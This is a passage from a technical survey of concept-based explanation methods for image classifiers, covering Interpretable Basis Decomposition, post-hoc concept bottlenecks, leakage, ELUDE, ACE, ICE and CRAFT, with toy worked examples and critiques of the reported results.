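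For networks with several layers after the convolutions, Zhou and colleagues decompose Grad-CAM's averaged gradient instead of the class weight vector. This gradient changes from picture to picture, so each picture has its own concepts and coefficients rather than sharing one explanation for the class. The parts add up to Grad-CAM's linear approximation of the logit, which may not equal the logit itself.

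### Many exact sums for one logit

The result depends considerably on which concepts are available. The following table shows how the same logit, from the same photograph and network, divides among different sets of concepts. The last row shows the result if the probe dataset had labels for rugs and pillows instead, with directions (0.95, 0, 0.32) and (0, 1, 0).

| Concepts available | Division of the logit |
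|---|---|
| bed | bed 6 + residual 6 |
| lamp | lamp 6.8 + residual 5.2 |
| bed and lamp | bed 3 + lamp 5 + residual 4 |
| rug and pillow | rug 10 + pillow 2 + residual 0 |

All four sums are exact. Adding lamp as a concept alongside bed halves the contribution of bed, although the network and the photograph are the same. Someone who saw only the last row might conclude that the network classifies bedrooms mainly by their rugs.

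The greedy search may not find the shortest residual either. With all four concepts available and a limit of two, it picks lamp first, because lamp is the best single match, and then rug. This leaves a residual of length 0.46, whereas rug and pillow would have left none.

IBD can also credit a concept that is absent from the image. Suppose a photograph shows a bed and no lamp, and its activation is (2, 0, 0). The logit is 6, and IBD with the concepts bed and lamp assigns 3 to each. The lamp gets a share because the bed's activation has a component along the lamp direction. Removing the bed would lower the logit by the full 6. Doumanoglou and colleagues describe the same problem with "car" and "red", where the features of a car count as red if the two directions are not perpendicular. IBD also leaves out the constant in each concept classifier, so a positive contribution doesn't mean that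 the classifier detected the concept.

*Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023), whose concepts do not come from labels, divides the activation rather than the class weights. With bed and lamp as the concepts, this approach splits the toy activation into 1.25 parts bed, 1.25 parts lamp and a remainder of (0, 0, 4). Multiplying by the class weights gives 3.75 for bed, 4.25 for lamp and 4 for the remainder, for the same total of 12. For the photograph with only a bed, it gives bed the full 6 and lamp nothing. The two approaches agree when the concept directions are perpendicular. When the directions overlap, they determine the concepts' combined total but not each concept's share.

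Dividing the activation gives the better answer here only because the bed moves the activation exactly along the bed direction. In the stripes example, stripes moved the activation along (1, 0) and brightness moved it along (1, 1), but the stripes classifier's direction was (0.71, −0.71). Suppose a class has weights (0, −1), so its logit falls with brightness and doesn't depend on stripes. IBD still selects "striped", with a coefficient of 0.71, because the classifier's direction is similar to the class vector. For a striped picture with zero brightness, the decomposition assigns 0.5 to stripes and −0.5 to the residual. These add up to the correct logit of 0, but only because the residual cancels the contribution from stripes, which should have been zero.

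An exact sum guarantees that no part of the logit is missing. The sum would be just as exact with random directions, or with the 660 concept names shuffled, so exactness doesn't guarantee that a name fits its direction or that a contribution is how much the score would fall without the concept.

### Living rooms, topiary and crosswalks

For a picture that a network classifies as a living room, Zhou and colleagues report contributions of 24.8% from wall, 9.3% from sofa and 6.25% from table. The residual is 40.2%, and concepts with smaller contributions make up the rest. Nearly every indoor picture contains a wall, so wall's contribution, the largest of any named concept, does little to explain why the network chose "living room" over "bedroom". As with TCAV, the same concept may support another class just as strongly.

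For a topiary garden, the contributions are 20.99% from hedge, 7.57% from palm, 6.60% from tail, 5.72% from brush, 5.17% from sculpture, 4.53% from sheep and 3.44% from flower, with a residual of 45.97%. Hedge and sculpture are plausible. Tail and sheep might appear because gardeners often clip topiary into animals, but they might also be the closest available labels for some leaf texture.

Explanations that look wrong are the most interesting. VGG16 correctly classified one picture as a crosswalk and another as a market, but "airplane" was among the main contributions to the first prediction and "sofa" among those to the second. ResNet18 gave the same answers with more relevant concepts. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that VGG16 may be right for the wrong reasons. Both networks misclassified a picture of a recreation room where a table was covered with playing cards. ResNet18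 called it an art school, with contributions from hand, paper and drawing, while VGG16 called it a cafeteria, with contributions from table, chair and map. The concepts make both mistakes understandable, since playing cards look somewhat like drawings or maps.

The airplane explanation has at least two readings. VGG16 might use a feature that represents airplanes to recognise crosswalks. Or the "airplane" direction might partly represent painted tarmac, which is common in pictures of airplanes on the ground, and which VGG16 could sensibly use to recognise a road crossing. In the second case, the label learned from Broden is at fault, rather than the network's reasoning. Adding airplanes to street pictures and checking whether the crosswalk score rises would help to distinguish these readings, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this. Their VGG16 examples use the Grad-CAM version of the method,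 so the contributions need not add up to the logit.

Gentile and colleagues later applied a similar decomposition to CLIP, whose text encoder provides the concept directions, so the method needs no labelled images. They decompose vectors from the weights of CLIP's attention heads, the parts of the network that move information between regions of an image. They found that a greedy search that only minimizes the residual can produce an incoherent set of concepts, so they add a bonus for candidates similar to the concepts already chosen. With this bonus, they decompose one vector into five concepts, including "pink red", "red telephone", "red and white factors" and "scarlet reds".

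This is much easier to read than "hedge, palm, tail, brush". However, the bonus depends on how similar the concepts are to each other, not on how close they are to the vector, so the chosen set may fit the vector less well. The bonus could also hide useful warnings, since a search weighted toward words related to "crosswalk" might have left out "airplane", the word that raised a suspicion about VGG16.

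### The size of the residual

Zhou and colleagues report a mean residual of 65.9% for scene classification with ResNet50, presumably as a share of the score, as in the examples above. On average, then, the named concepts account for only about a third of the score. The living-room and topiary examples have smaller residuals, so they may make the method look better than it is, although the paper does not state which network produced them.

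The researchers conclude that most of the network's behaviour lies outside the explained concepts. They add that even a vast vocabulary might not remove the residual, because a network may use visual features that match no natural human concept. Both points are reasonable, but the 65.9% figure also depends on how the search works. The search keeps only a few concepts and allows no negative coefficients, so some of the residual may lie along the directions of concepts labelled in Broden. In the toy network, stopping after lamp would leave part of the bed direction in the residual.

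Centring may also contribute. If v̄ is the average of the classifier's weights, as the notation suggests, the coordinates of every concept direction add up to zero, so no combination of these directions can reproduce a constant added to all the coordinates of w. In the toy network, w = (3, 2, 1) is the sum of (2, 2, 2) and (1, 0, −1). The constant part contributes 2·(2 + 1 + 4) = 14 to the logit, and with centred directions all of it would go to the residual.

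Treating the residual as a measure of unexplained behaviour has a more basic problem. Suppose we subtract (0, 0, 1) from every class's weight vector in the toy network. Every logit for the photograph falls by 4, so the softmax probabilities stay the same, as they do for any other picture. The weights for "bedroom" are now (3, 2, 0), and the decomposition is bed 3 + lamp 5 with no residual. So two networks that always give the same probabilities can have residuals of 33% and 0%. Decomposing the difference between two classes' weight vectors, such as "bedroom" minus "kitchen", would avoid this, because the subtracted vector cancels. It would also remove much of the credit that a wall receives in every indoor scene.

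A small residual would not prove much either. ResNet18 has 512 units in its last layer, so even 660 random directions would normally be enough to reproduce any class vector exactly if the coefficients were unrestricted. ResNet50 has 2,048 units, too many for 660 directions to span the space. Limiting the number of concepts and the sign of their coefficients makes a good fit less likely by chance, but judging the fit would still require a comparison with directions learned from shuffled labels.

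Yeh and colleagues describe a different measure of whether a set of concepts is sufficient, called the completeness score. A trained function reconstructs the layer's output from the concept scores, and the rest of the network classifies pictures using only that reconstruction. The score is 1 if the accuracy matches the original network's and 0 if it is no better than guessing. Unlike IBD's residual, this score doesn't count a shift common to all classes as unexplained. But it also doesn't test whether the concepts' names are right, because enough random directions would preserve all the information in the layer and score 1.

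### What the raters preferred

Zhou and colleagues asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to compare explanations of scene predictions. Each worker saw two explanations of the same prediction, attributed to "Robot A" and "Robot B", and rated on a five-point scale which robot was more reasonable. An explanation had at most four heatmaps, each shown as a mask of its brightest 20% of pixels, and a heatmap could be labeled with a concept name. For each network and each pair of methods, at least 40 workers provided 200 ratings.

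On average, the workers found IBD more reasonable than CAM, Grad-CAM and Network Dissection for all the networks tested. The comparisons with CAM and Grad-CAM were uneven, because those methods produce a single unlabeled heatmap. One worker preferred CAM's explanation as simpler and slightly more accurate, while another preferred IBD's because it had more pictures and details.

The comparison with Network Dissection is fairer, since both explanations consisted of several named heatmaps. The baseline showed the units that contributed most to the logit, with their Network Dissection labels. For a picture of a locker room, one worker objected that the baseline explanation contained features that don't belong there. IBD's labels therefore seem more plausible than those of single units.

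However, the workers could judge only whether an explanation was plausible, not whether it was faithful. They rated how well the named objects suited the scene and had no way of knowing what the network had computed. A method that simply listed things usually found in a locker room would probably do very well in this test. If VGG16 really does use an airplane feature to recognise crosswalks, a faithful explanation will include "airplane", and most people will call it unreasonable. The Network Dissection explanations were less popular but, as arithmetic, just as faithful, because the units' contributions also add up exactly to the logit, with no residual.

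A second experiment comes closer to testing whether the explanations reveal something about the networks. Workers compared two networks that had made the same prediction, using the same explanation method for both. One was always ResNet50, and the other was AlexNet, VGG16, ResNet18 or a mirrored copy of ResNet50. With IBD, the workers tended to prefer ResNet50 to the three weaker networks and rated the two versions of ResNet50 as mostly equivalent. IBD did better than CAM and about as well as or marginally better than Grad-CAM.

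The workers' answers can be checked here because ResNet50 is the better classifier. But its concept classifiers also had the highest mAP. If the directions for "stove" and "door" are more accurate in ResNet50, its explanations will look more sensible even if it makes decisions the same way as AlexNet. The workers might have responded to more accurate concept labels rather than better reasoning. Grad-CAM's similar result suggests that concept names did little to help people choose the better network.

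### A later benchmark

In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) tested IBD by removing parts of images and measuring how the network responds. They used seven Places365 classes and the ResNet18 from the original work, and took the concept directions from the method's public code repository, CSAILVision's *IBD*.

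Each method divided the prediction into four components, and the researchers computed a heatmap for each component. They then removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels, starting with the most important patches in all four heatmaps at once, and recorded how the class score fell. The area under the resulting curve is low if the score falls early. Using four heatmaps should lower the area if they highlight different pieces of important evidence, but has no advantage over using one if all four are identical.

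| Components | Area under the curve (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| A single, undivided explanation | 3.60 |
| Four random subspaces | 3.23 |
| IBD concepts | 2.57 |
| Subspaces fitted to the activations (DSA) | 2.40 |
| Subspaces fitted to the activations and the network's response (DRSA) | 2.16 |

IBD clearly improved on the undivided explanation and probably on random subspaces, which suggests that its concept directions separate different pieces of evidence better than chance. The two methods that Chormai and colleagues developed, DSA and DRSA, had lower (better) scores. However, IBD trailed DSA by only 0.17 and DRSA by 0.41, and the error bars were as large as 0.40, so the order of these three methods is uncertain. Each IBD concept is also a single direction, whereas the other methods divided the entire 512-dimensional layer among four subspaces.

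The benchmark doesn't reproduce IBD exactly. Chormai and colleagues had to adapt their procedure to concept directions that overlap, and the adapted version doesn't guarantee positive contributions even when the network's response agrees perfectly with the activation. Their criterion also favours components in different places, so it would penalise a correct explanation in which two concepts, such as a sofa and its cushions, occupy the same pixels. The procedure uses only the directions, so swapping the labels "sofa" and "airplane" would not change IBD's score.

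## Post-hoc concept bottleneck models: refitting the last layer on concept scores

Interpretable Basis Decomposition keeps the network's last layer, and the residual often accounts for much of each prediction. Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, remove the residual by replacing the last layer. They turn each activation into a list of concept scores and train a new classifier that receives only those scores. The new model's logits are therefore exact sums over concepts.

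The name comes from the concept bottleneck model, a network trained from the start to predict labelled concepts and then use them to predict the class. It needs concept labels on its training pictures, whereas the post-hoc version can learn its concepts from a separate probe dataset. On the bird dataset CUB, Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that an ordinary bottleneck model needed about 20 times as many annotations as the post-hoc one to reach a similar accuracy. With every training picture annotated, the ordinary model was more accurate (62.9% against 58.8%).

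### The concept bank and the new classifier

For each concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues train a linear SVM on the activations of 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without it. The resulting concept directions, c₁ to c_N, form the concept bank. A picture with activation a receives the score

pᵢ = (a · cᵢ)/‖cᵢ‖²

for concept i, and its logit for class k is

Σᵢ wₖᵢ pᵢ + bₖ.

The weights w and constants b come from training on the task's own labelled pictures. For N concepts and K classes, training minimises

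average classification loss + λ/(NK) · [α Σ|w| + (1 − α) Σw²],

where λ sets the strength of the penalty and α is 0.99. Penalising absolute values pushes many weights to zero, so each class depends on fewer concepts. The weights can also be negative, which Interpretable Basis Decomposition does not allow.

The toy photograph, with activation (2, 1, 4), scores 2 for bed and 2 for lamp. If the new classifier learned the weights 1.5 and 2.5, the "bedroom" logit would be 3 + 5 = 8. Interpretable Basis Decomposition found the same two contributions, but it also included 4 from unit 3, which the new model omits. A photograph with activation (2, 1, 0) would also get 8, although the old network gives the first photograph 12 and the second 8. If only unit 3 separates bedrooms from kitchens, the new model can't separate them, whatever weights it learns.

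A bottleneck uses its directions only to detect concepts, so a direction like the one that misled TCAV in the stripes example does less harm here. But a "car" classifier that relies on roads is still as much of a problem.

### Accuracy and the hybrid model

The concepts for everyday pictures come from Broden, those for birds from CUB, and the eight clinical concepts for skin lesions from a dermatology dataset. The hybrid model in the last column adds a residual term.

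| Task | Measure | Original | Concepts only | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | accuracy | 0.888 | 0.777 | 0.871 |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds) | accuracy | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| COCO-Stuff (20 objects) | mean average precision | 0.770 | 0.741 | 0.768 |
| CUB (200 bird species) | accuracy | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | area under the ROC curve | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
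| ISIC (skin lesions) | area under the ROC curve | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

Yuksekgonul and colleagues are generous in calling the concept-only model comparable to the original on every dataset except CIFAR-100. Its error rate on CIFAR-10 nearly doubles, from 11.2% to 22.3%, and its ISIC score loses more than a quarter of its margin over chance (0.5). A replication, *[Re] On the Reproducibility of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, confirmed most of the original claims but could not sufficiently replicate the claim that performance is preserved. The HAM10000 result is impressive for eight concepts, though a comparison with eight random directions would show how much of it depends on the concepts.

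The hybrid restores most of the lost accuracy. After training the concept classifier, the researchers freeze it and fit a second linear function, r(a) = wᵣ · a + bᵣ, so that the sum of the two logits predicts the class. On CIFAR-100, adding the second function must change at least 16% of predictions. The researchers report that these changes correct mistakes and mostly affect predictions in which the concept model has little confidence.

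But r receives the whole activation, including what the concept scores already cover. It could subtract 3 along the bed direction and cancel bed's contribution while the displayed explanation still lists "bed +3". A concept's net effect may therefore differ between the two models even though, as "Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models" points out, their concept weights are the same.

### Directions from text

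When there are no labelled pictures of a concept, Yuksekgonul and colleagues take the concept direction from CLIP's text encoder, such as its vector for "stripes". For each class, they look up related words in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday knowledge, using relations such as "has a", "is a" and "made of". For "cat", the "has a" relation gives "whiskers" and "sharp claws".

With these directions, accuracy rose from 0.777 to 0.833 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.520 to 0.600 on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-100 bank also grew from 170 concepts to 527, and the extra inputs alone could improve a classifier. The CIFAR-10 bank grew only to 206, so size is a less likely explanation there. Choosing words by their relation to the classes probably helped on both datasets, but it also adds words that explain little, such as "canine" for the class "dog". The method needs a network that embeds images and text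 in the same space, and the researchers consider CLIP less reliable for specialist concepts such as "blue-whitish veil", a sign of melanoma.

### Editing by concept weight

Because the new model depends on concepts only through its weights, a user can remove a concept from a class by setting one weight to zero. Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this on classes whose training pictures shared a misleading concept. In one case, every training picture of a table also contained a dog, while the test pictures did not. Over ten such cases, setting the misleading concept's weight to zero raised average accuracy from 0.656 to 0.686. Also enlarging the class's remaining weights to compensate raised it to 0.750, so most of the gain came from the rescaling. Retraining on pictures like the test pictures gave 0.859.

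The researchers then asked 30 volunteers who work in machine learning to choose the edits. In each of nine cases, a volunteer saw the ten concepts with the largest positive weights for the affected class and removed those that seemed likely to hurt the model on other data. The volunteers did not know what the misleading companion was and saw no accuracy figures until the end.

| Edit to the concept-only model | Accuracy on the affected class |
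|---|---|
| None | 0.620 |
| Random removals, same number | 0.604 |
| Volunteers' removals | 0.719 |
| Best removals, chosen with the test pictures | 0.740 |
| Retraining on pictures like the test's | 0.824 |

The volunteers took about 34 seconds per case, and each of the 30 improved the model on average. Since random removals slightly harmed it, the concept names must have carried useful information about what the weights do. This is better evidence than ratings of plausibility, because the researchers measured a change in the model's behaviour. The gains for the whole task are smaller than the table suggests. In a case with cars in snow, the volunteers' edits to the hybrid raised accuracy on cars from 64% to 81%, but accuracy over all five classes rose only from 78% to 82%.

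### Which model the sum explains

These edits don't change the original network, so if it relied on dogs to recognise tables, it still does. The concept sum explains the new model, and it explains the original network only as far as the two agree.

The concept-only model can have similar accuracy to the original and still make different predictions. On CUB, the original is right for 61.2% of pictures and the concept-only model for 58.8%, so they could predict the same class for as few as 20% of the pictures or as many as 97.6%. On CIFAR-100, they must disagree on at least 18%. The training objective doesn't reward agreement with the original, because it uses the true classes instead of the original's predictions. For the CIFAR, COCO-Stuff and ISIC tasks, the "original" is itself a linear classifier that the researchers trained on another network's activations.

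### ELUDE: labelled attributes first, then the remainder

Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *ELUDE*, fit the old model's answers directly. For each picture x in the probe dataset, they take the class the model predicts and a list A(x) of zeros and ones that records which attributes people marked as present. ELUDE then works in two stages:

1. Train a sparse linear classifier, W · A(x), to predict the model's answers from the attributes alone.
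2. Freeze W, and add a term V · (U a) that corrects the remaining errors, where U reduces the activation a to a few unlabelled features.

The two parts are trained one after the other because, if they were trained together, the second could copy the network's last layer and make the attributes unnecessary. Limiting U to a few features keeps the remainder small enough to inspect.

Ramaswamy and colleagues applied ELUDE to a ResNet18 trained on Places365, using 112 object and part labels from ADE20k. They first fitted an unrestricted linear classifier to the activations to get an upper bound on the share of the model's predictions that a linear classifier could reproduce on these images. When the model only had to tell indoor from outdoor scenes, the bound was 97.7%, and six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) reproduced 95.7% of its predictions. When it had to choose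 among 16 groups of scenes, the bound was 78.0%, and the labelled attributes alone reproduced 46.2%. Adding eight unlabelled features raised the share reproduced to over 75%.

The 46.2% is spread very unevenly across the groups. The attributes reproduced 99.0% of the model's "home or hotel" answers but none of its answers for seven of the 16 groups. Homes and hotels are common in ADE20k, so always answering "home or hotel" would also reproduce a fair share of the model's answers. The researchers found that one unlabelled feature responded most to castle-like buildings, so the second stage can help identify missing labels.

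Both methods produce a sum with a remainder, but ELUDE reports how often its sum reproduces the original model's answers. ELUDE's first stage only imitates the original model, like the 37-concept explanation of a bedroom. ELUDE also needs human labels for each new picture it explains, whereas a concept bank can score any picture.

ELUDE's attributes reproduced only 29.4% of the predictions of a bird concept bottleneck model trained on concepts and classes together, hardly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18. ELUDE may account for some of the shortfall, because it was fitted on only about 17 pictures per species. But adding eight features from the model's own concept layer raised the figure to over 80%, so the concept scores apparently contained a good deal of information that the attribute labels did not.

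### Leakage

Researchers call this surplus "leakage". Suppose bedrooms and hotel rooms both contain beds, and the bed score averages 2.1 for bedrooms and 1.7 for hotel rooms. A classifier can use this difference to tell them apart, even though the correct label for both is "bed present". The explanation will then attribute the distinction to "bed".

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines task leakage as I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y), where C is the true concept label, Ĉ is the model's representation of the concept, and Y is the class. I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Under this definition, some leakage comes from coarse labels. A score that accurately reflected the size of the bed would also leak, because the label records only whether a bed is present.

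Even random directions can leak all the information in a layer if there are enough of them. The new classifier can then reproduce the old classifier from their scores, whatever the directions are named. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows that fewer directions are enough when the activations occupy only part of the space. On CIFAR-100, several bottlenecks with named concepts were only marginally more accurate than bottlenecks with the same number of random directions. High accuracy is therefore very weak evidence that the scores mean what their names suggest.

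Schmalwasser and colleagues propose a better test, replacing the trained last layer with the correct rule for deriving classes from concepts. They used artificial pictures that each showed one shape, with 36 classes defined by shape, colour and texture. When the concept directions came from pictures that looked quite different from the task's, the trained last layer was 100% accurate and the correct rule was 21% accurate. The last layer had learned to work with scores that did not match the concepts they were named after. With directions from the task's own pictures, both reached 100%.

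The mismatch in this test is a problem with the probe dataset, and the researchers stress that it can occur without leakage. They suggest checking for it by training a classifier to tell probe pictures from task pictures by their activations, which requires no concept labels for the task. In their experiment, how easily the classifier did this correlated with the size of the errors in the concept scores at above 0.9.

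Labels from another model can fail in a similar way. With labels from Grounding DINO, an object detector, the trained last layer was again 100% accurate, but the correct rule was only 4% accurate, barely above guessing. When a random quarter of the correct labels were flipped instead, the rule was still 98% accurate. Random mistakes largely cancel during training, but systematic ones, such as labelling every patch of water "boat", become part of the concept. The detector was trained on natural pictures, so artificial shapes are especially hard for it.

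One remedy for leakage is to round every score to "present" or "absent". This also discards information, and *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (2026) reports losses of 0.58 and 5.11 percentage points in two settings. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) instead penalises surplus information during training and reports substantially less leakage. However, a low leakage score can be misleading. In *Measuring What Matters* (2026), the architecture with almost no measured leakage predicts the class from the image rather than from its concepts.

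### Bottlenecks from a network's own features

A bank of concepts chosen in advance may omit what the network uses. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore start from the network's own features:

1. Train a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a larger set.
2. Show GPT-4.1, a model that accepts images and text, ten pictures that strongly activate a feature and ten that don't, and have it name the feature.
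3. Have GPT-4.1 mark the named concept as present or absent in up to about 1,000 pictures.
4. Train a concept classifier on these labels and a sparse linear classifier on its scores.

De Santis and colleagues include steps 3 and 4, even though the autoencoder already supplies a score for each feature, because a name is only a hypothesis about a feature. Relearning the concept from its name should make the score match the name more closely, but it also makes the score less closely tied to the feature the network computed.

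To limit leakage, the comparison uses models with the same number of contributing concepts, defined as the average number needed to cover 95% of the total absolute contribution to a class score. The table gives accuracy at five contributing concepts. The label-free bottleneck takes its concepts from a language model's suggestions.

| Dataset | Original network | Network's own features | Label-free bottleneck |
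|---|---|---|---|
| CUB | 76.67% | 73.70% | 58.08% |
| ISIC2018 (skin lesions) | 79.37% | 72.75% | 61.44% |
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 72.18% | 62.20% |

These are large gains over the label-free bottleneck for equally short explanations. As a check, the researchers replaced the concept names on CUB with random words and repeated the annotation. With three to five contributing concepts, the real concepts were more accurate than the random words, but with ten or more the two were about equally accurate. Short explanations therefore reduce leakage but don't eliminate it, and De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that bottlenecks trained on random words remain far more accurate than chance.

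*AnyBottle* (2026) also uses features found without labels, but it adds them one at a time, using the cases where the bottleneck and an unrestricted classifier on the same network disagree to choose each one. It reports accuracy close to the unrestricted classifier's, with fewer concepts than earlier bottlenecks that need no annotations. Choosing features this way also pushes the bottleneck's predictions towards the unrestricted classifier's, which training on the true classes alone does not do.

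## Decomposing a prediction with concepts found without labels

De Santis and colleagues start from patterns in a network's activations but train a new classifier on them. Such patterns can also explain the original classifier, and this doesn't require choosing the concepts in advance.

Labels are expensive to collect, and they also restrict an explanation to concepts that someone thought to list. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) found that Inception-V3's most important concept for the class "basketball" was the players' jerseys, not the ball. Of the 50 training pictures they inspected, 48 contained a jersey. A TCAV user would have had to suspect that jerseys mattered before testing for them.

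Without labels, a method needs some other assumption about what a concept looks like in the activations. Doumanoglou and colleagues, for example, assume that each location in an image shows only a few concepts, since a patch that shows part of a car doesn't also show a plane or the sky. They look for a rotation of the activation space in which only a few coordinates are active at each location. All such methods still need a collection of pictures, and the concepts they find depend on that collection.

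### ACE: clustering pieces of pictures

Automated Concept-based Explanation (ACE), the method of Ghorbani and colleagues, assumes that pieces of pictures showing the same concept have similar activations. For one class, it works as follows:

1. Take about 50 pictures of the class and cut each one up three times, into 15, 50 and 80 segments, to capture textures, parts and whole objects.
2. Enlarge each segment to the network's input size and record its activation.
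3. Cluster the activations and discard segments that lie far from the centre of their cluster.
4. Treat each cluster as a concept and compute its TCAV score for the class.

The researchers applied ACE to 100 ImageNet classes and asked 30 people to find the odd one out among six images. The participants were right 99% of the time with ACE's clusters and 97% of the time with labelled Broden concepts. They agreed less when describing a cluster in one word. On average, 56% used the most common word or a synonym. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and eight wrote "face" or "head". The choice of word matters because a network that responds to faces will behave differently from one that responds to people when someone turns away from the camera.

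To test whether the clusters matter to the network, Ghorbani and colleagues pasted segments from a class's four most important concepts at random positions on a blank image. For 20 of the classes, including "zebra", the network classified more than 80% of these images correctly. This is good evidence that the segments, however people label them, contain enough information for the network to recognize those classes, and it suggests that the arrangement of the parts matters little for them.

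However, ACE can't divide a prediction among its concepts. It discards some segments, represents each of the others only by its cluster, and scores each cluster separately, so the logit can't be recovered from the clusters.

### ICE: directions and amounts

Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, replace the clustering with a step that they can approximately reverse. Their method, ICE, collects the activations of a class's pictures in a table V, with one row for each location in each picture and one column for each unit. It then looks for two smaller tables, S and P, such that

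V = SP + U.

Each of the k rows of P is a concept direction, S gives the amount of each concept at each location, and U is the remainder. The user chooses k, and non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) makes the sum of the squared entries of U as small as it can while keeping every entry of S and P non-negative. Concepts can therefore add to one another but not cancel. NMF suits activations that have passed through a ReLU, because these are never negative.

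For a new picture, ICE keeps P fixed and finds the best non-negative amounts. If only pooling and a linear layer follow, the logit is

w · a + b = Σₖ sₖ (pₖ · w) + u · w + b,

where sₖ is the pooled amount of concept k, pₖ is its direction and u is the pooled remainder. The class weight of a concept is pₖ · w, which is the same for every picture, and its contribution is the amount times this weight.

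Suppose that ICE, fitted to many bedroom pictures in the toy network, finds the directions p₁ = (2, 0, 1) and p₂ = (0, 0, 1). With w = (3, 2, 1), their class weights are 7 and 1. The photograph used earlier then divides like this:

| Region | Activation | Amount of p₁ | Amount of p₂ | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 0, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | 1 | (0, 1, 0) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) |
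| 4 | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 | (0, 0, 0) |
| Whole image | (2, 1, 4) | 1 | 3 | (0, 1, 0) |
| Contribution to the logit | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The two concepts account for 10 of the 12. The missing 2 comes from unit 2, which the factorisation dropped because it is only weakly active in these pictures. NMF finds directions that reproduce the activations well without using the class weights, so it can lose a faint feature that decides the class. Interpretable Basis Decomposition has the opposite bias because it fits the class weights without using how active each unit is.

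The directions have no names at this stage. Zhang and colleagues show people the pictures with the largest amounts of a concept, highlight the regions where it is strong, and let the viewers name it. The name they choose does not change the contribution of p₁, which is 7.

Other factorisations are possible. Principal component analysis (PCA), which allows negative numbers, reproduced the network's outputs best, with NMF close behind and clustering last. To compare how recognisable the concepts were, Zhang and colleagues showed participants a picture with one concept highlighted and asked which of five sets of example pictures it matched. Guessing would be right 20% of the time, and they excluded participants who scored below that.

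| Network and pictures | NMF | Clustering | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, CUB birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings but beat clustering significantly only in the second. NMF is therefore a reasonable compromise, as its fidelity is nearly that of PCA and its concepts are at least as recognisable as clusters. Participants were poor judges of their own understanding. In the first setting, those who saw PCA concepts were right only half as often as those who saw NMF concepts but were about as confident, at 78% on average.

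With NMF, the number of concepts, k, also affects which concepts are found. Raising k from 10 to 11 may change all of them, so a concept the user had already named may disappear. PCA keeps its earlier directions when k increases.

### CRAFT: sub-concepts and heatmaps

CRAFT, by Fel and colleagues, also uses NMF. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) lists three additions. The first is recursion, in which CRAFT factorises activations from an earlier part of the network to split a concept into sub-concepts. This can help when a concept seems to mix several things.

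CRAFT also estimates importance differently. It varies the concept amounts and measures how much of the variation in the output each concept causes (a Sobol index). This doesn't require the later layers to be linear, but because the indices measure variation, they don't divide the logit into signed contributions as ICE does.

The third is a heatmap for each concept. The amounts come from solving an optimisation problem, so there is no simple formula to differentiate. Implicit differentiation gets the derivatives from the conditions the solution must satisfy, and ordinary attribution methods can then trace a concept back to the pixels. Fel and colleagues used this method to locate the two concepts behind the astronaut's "shovel" label. The factorisation supplied only the directions, amounts and locations, and the names "dirt" and "ski pants" are interpretations added afterwards.

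### What reconstruction guarantees

Kůr and colleagues describe these methods as autoencoders. An encoder turns an activation into concept amounts, and a decoder turns the amounts back into an approximate activation. In ICE, the encoder finds the best amounts for the fixed directions, and the decoder multiplies each direction by its amount and sums the results. Feeding the approximate activation to the rest of the network, h, gives a reconstructed score, which is 10 in the toy example.

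They define three errors, each a root mean square over a set of pictures:

- The reconstruction error is the distance between the activation and its reconstruction.
- The fidelity error is the difference between the original output and the reconstructed output.
- The completeness error is the smallest difference that any function of the concept amounts could achieve, if it were free to replace the decoder and h.

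The errors always satisfy

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error.

The first inequality holds because the decoder followed by h is one of the allowed functions. The second holds because the output of h changes by at most L per unit of distance that the activation moves. For a single logit computed from the pooled activation, L is the length of w.

Suppose every picture in the toy network loses the same remainder, (0, 1, 0), after pooling. The reconstruction error is 1, the fidelity error is 2, and L is √14 = 3.74, so the second inequality becomes 2 ≤ 3.74. The completeness error is 0, because a new function could add the missing 2 to every score. So an explanation can miss part of each score even when its concepts are complete.

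If the decoder and h are both linear, apart from constants, the reconstructed score is a constant plus one term per concept. In the toy explanation, removing p₂ lowers the score from 10 to 7, and adding p₂ alone to an empty explanation raises it from 0 to 3. Multiplying p₂'s class weight by its amount also gives 3. All three ways of measuring a contribution agree, and the contributions add up exactly to the reconstructed score of 10, which differs from the original score of 12 by the fidelity error.

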